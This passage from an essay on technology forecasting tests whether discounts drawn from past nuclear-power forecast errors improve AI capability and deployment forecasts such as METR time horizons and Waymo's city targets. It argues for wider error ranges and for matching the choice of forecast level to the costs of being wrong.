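The level discount depends heavily on how far ahead the forecast looks. The factor of ten applies to a forecast 25 years ahead, so it is too large for a two-year forecast. The growth discount stays between 0.36 and 0.50, which makes it the better candidate to apply to other technologies.

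The discount of 0.36 is still less precise than it looks. The 92 GW figure for 1975 was an estimate made during that year, and the true number was probably nearer 79 GW, judging by Krymm and Woite's later figures. Measuring actual growth from 79 GW raises the discount to 0.41.

Choosing a different nuclear projection changes the answer much more. The figures of 0.10 and 0.36 come from one of the worst projections in the record. The 1962 forecast of American capacity in 1980 was 40 GW and the outcome was about 51 GW, so its level "discount" is 1.28. The IEA's world scenario from 2000 has the same ratio, with 323 GW projected and an outcome of 415 GW. The growth formula gives no meaningful discount for the IAEA's low case from that year, which projected a decline when capacity grew.

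### Trying the discounts on AI

METR's time horizons provide a test of a capability forecast that extends the seven-month doubling trend from a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. The solar correction in the table applies the same growth formula to Creutzig's figures and gives a *G* between 1.2 and 2.2.

| Forecast made in March 2025 | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, uncorrected | 7 hours |
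| With the nuclear level discount (0.10) | 0.7 hours |
| With the nuclear growth discount (0.36) | 2 hours |
| With the solar growth correction (1.2–2.2) | 10–74 hours |
| METR's estimate | Up to 27 hours |

The level discount gives a nonsensical forecast, because it puts the horizon below the one hour that models had already reached. The growth discount gives a more sensible forecast, but one that is still too low by a factor of 13. Without a discount, the forecast would have been off by less than a factor of four. If the forecaster had started from the faster four-month doubling time of the most recent models, the growth discount would have cut a good forecast of 32 hours to three and a half hours.

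Part of the gap may come from METR's changes to its tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that an update in early 2026 added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. A comparison from before that update avoids most of this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP. The seven-month trend would have predicted 2.2 hours, and the discounted version 1.3 hours. The changes in tasks would have to be very large for the discount to be justified.

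The solar range contains METR's estimate, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for the solar analogy. It would also be a mistake to switch to that analogy because it happened to fit a single 20-month period.

The growth discount does better on some deployment forecasts. Waymo's plan for 2026 implied growth from six metropolitan areas to at least 26 cities, and by late October it had reached 15. Applying the growth discount to Waymo's figure gives 6 × (26/6)^0.36, or about 10 cities. This is closer to 15 than 26 is, in both absolute and ratio terms, but it is still too low. A discount of about 0.63 would have given 15. The level discount would have given fewer than three cities, less than half the number Waymo started with.

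This success is only weak evidence for a discount. Waymo's figure was a company plan, included here because the company is going to miss it, and any mild discount improves a forecast that was too high. A discount would have worsened OpenAI's forecast of its 2024 revenue, which was already far too low. A discount for AI deployment is useful only if someone can tell in advance which forecasts need it. The distinction between small and large units at least separates these two cases.

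### What one bad case can support

The nuclear record can justify discounting an AI forecast by much less than the nuclear forecast's own error. Suppose someone thinks a 25-year AI deployment forecast has a one-in-five chance of failing as badly as the nuclear one, which would leave deployment at about 10% of the forecast, and is otherwise about right. The average outcome is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 1, or 82% of the forecast. That is a discount of 18%, compared with the 90% that the nuclear ratio alone suggests. If there is also some chance that AI deployment exceeds its forecast, as solar did, the average could be higher than the original forecast. The one-in-five chance is a guess, but stating it is useful because it separates how large the nuclear error was from how likely AI is to repeat it.

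The case for a wider range is easier to make, and it has better data behind it. Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at many points in the past, forecast the costs of their 53 technologies by extending recent trends, and measured the errors. Their simplest model gives the typical size of an error, on a logarithmic scale, as

*K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

where τ is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *K* is the size of the random variation from year to year. The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate over time. The second comes from having misjudged the trend in the first place, and it dominates in long forecasts.

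With five years of data, the typical error 25 years ahead is almost four times the error five years ahead. Goodman and Krymm's errors grew by a similar amount, from a factor of 1.9 in 1980 to a factor of ten in 2000. They were forecasting capacity, not cost, so the agreement may be partly luck. If it isn't, their errors were less unusual than they seem, and their real fault was publishing such a narrow range around a 25-year extrapolation.

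The same formula gives a range for the AI forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year, and fitted two curves to the relationship. For something that doubles every seven months, the curves imply a *K* of about 0.6 or 0.9. With six years of data and a forecast 20 months ahead, the typical error is then a factor of 2.3 or 3.9. Around a central forecast of 7 hours, the wider range runs from about 2 to 28 hours and should contain the outcome roughly two times in three. METR's 27 hours is just inside it. The range is only a rough guide, because the pattern comes from the costs of technologies such as chemicals and transistors, nearly all of which improve more slowly than the AI models it is applied to here. Even so, that range, if published in March 2025, would look much better today than a single forecast of either 7 hours or 2 hours.

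Long-term forecasts of AI need even wider ranges. Most of the recent errors in capability forecasts were underestimates, so widening the ranges only downward, as people tend to do when they cite nuclear power, would not have covered them.

Different kinds of forecast also need different corrections. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technical changes themselves. In the collection that Mullins checked, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded but only 18% of economic ones. These results suggest that a good record in predicting what AI can do justifies only limited trust in a forecaster's predictions about productivity or jobs, though they don't show that forecasts of effects are always too high. Forecasters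 in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI benchmark results and overestimated green hydrogen, so their forecasts needed corrections in opposite directions.

### Checking the forecaster

The size of the discount could depend partly on who made the forecast. Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021), in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*, argue that energy scenarios influence people by being credible, whether or not they are accurate. Companies and campaign groups use them to push policy in their own favour, while government agencies tend to stay close to the political consensus and avoid anything surprising. Such an agency could unintentionally overestimate an established technology's growth and underestimate a new one's.

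One scientist critical of the IEA told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the agency's scenarios was "basically dictated". The claim is second-hand, and it would not explain Greenpeace's low figures for solar power. As in the nuclear record, what forecasters want is not a reliable guide to whether their forecasts will be too high or too low.

Checking a forecast's assumptions is more productive than choosing a discount. A careful reader in 1975 could have seen that Goodman and Krymm hardly varied total generating capacity between their two cases. A reader of an AI deployment forecast can similarly check, for example, whether its low case allows for customers who try an AI agent and then stop using it. A reader of a capability forecast can check whether it includes results for more than one doubling time.

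### A discount is also a forecast

Discounting a forecast produces another forecast, which needs its own track record before anyone should trust it. "About 2 hours by November 2026" is as definite a prediction as "about 7 hours", although sceptics sometimes present the discount as the cautious choice. People who say that AI forecasts deserve a large discount seldom give the resulting number, which makes their predictions hard to grade.

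Discounting a forecast can also change the outcome. Göke and colleagues note that higher solar projections from the IEA might have encouraged more investment and therefore more solar power. Similarly, if lenders discount forecasts of AI use and charge data centres more for credit, companies will build fewer of them. The lower forecast will then look accurate, even if the original would have been right with cheaper credit. This applies mostly to deployment, and less to research that a company can fund with its own money.

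Overestimates and underestimates rarely do equal harm, and which is worse depends on who is using the forecast. If a utility builds a gas plant for data centres that never open, its customers will pay for it for decades. A government that prepares safety rules for AI agents a year too early wastes some effort, but if it is a year too late, the agents may already be in use everywhere. It makes sense for the utility to plan for less than the central forecast and for the government to plan for more.

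Inventory planning has a standard rule for calculating this. If having too little costs *s* per unit and having too much costs *e* per unit, the best plan is to prepare for the level that the outcome has an *s*/(*s* + *e*) chance of staying below. Suppose a regulator in March 2025 thought being surprised by a capable model was three times as bad as preparing for one that did not come. Using the wider range calculated above, it should have prepared for a time horizon of about 18 hours by November 2026. An investor who thought overestimating the time horizon was three times as bad as underestimating it should have counted on only about 3 hours. Both would have used the same central forecast of 7 hours, and neither would have needed the nuclear discount.
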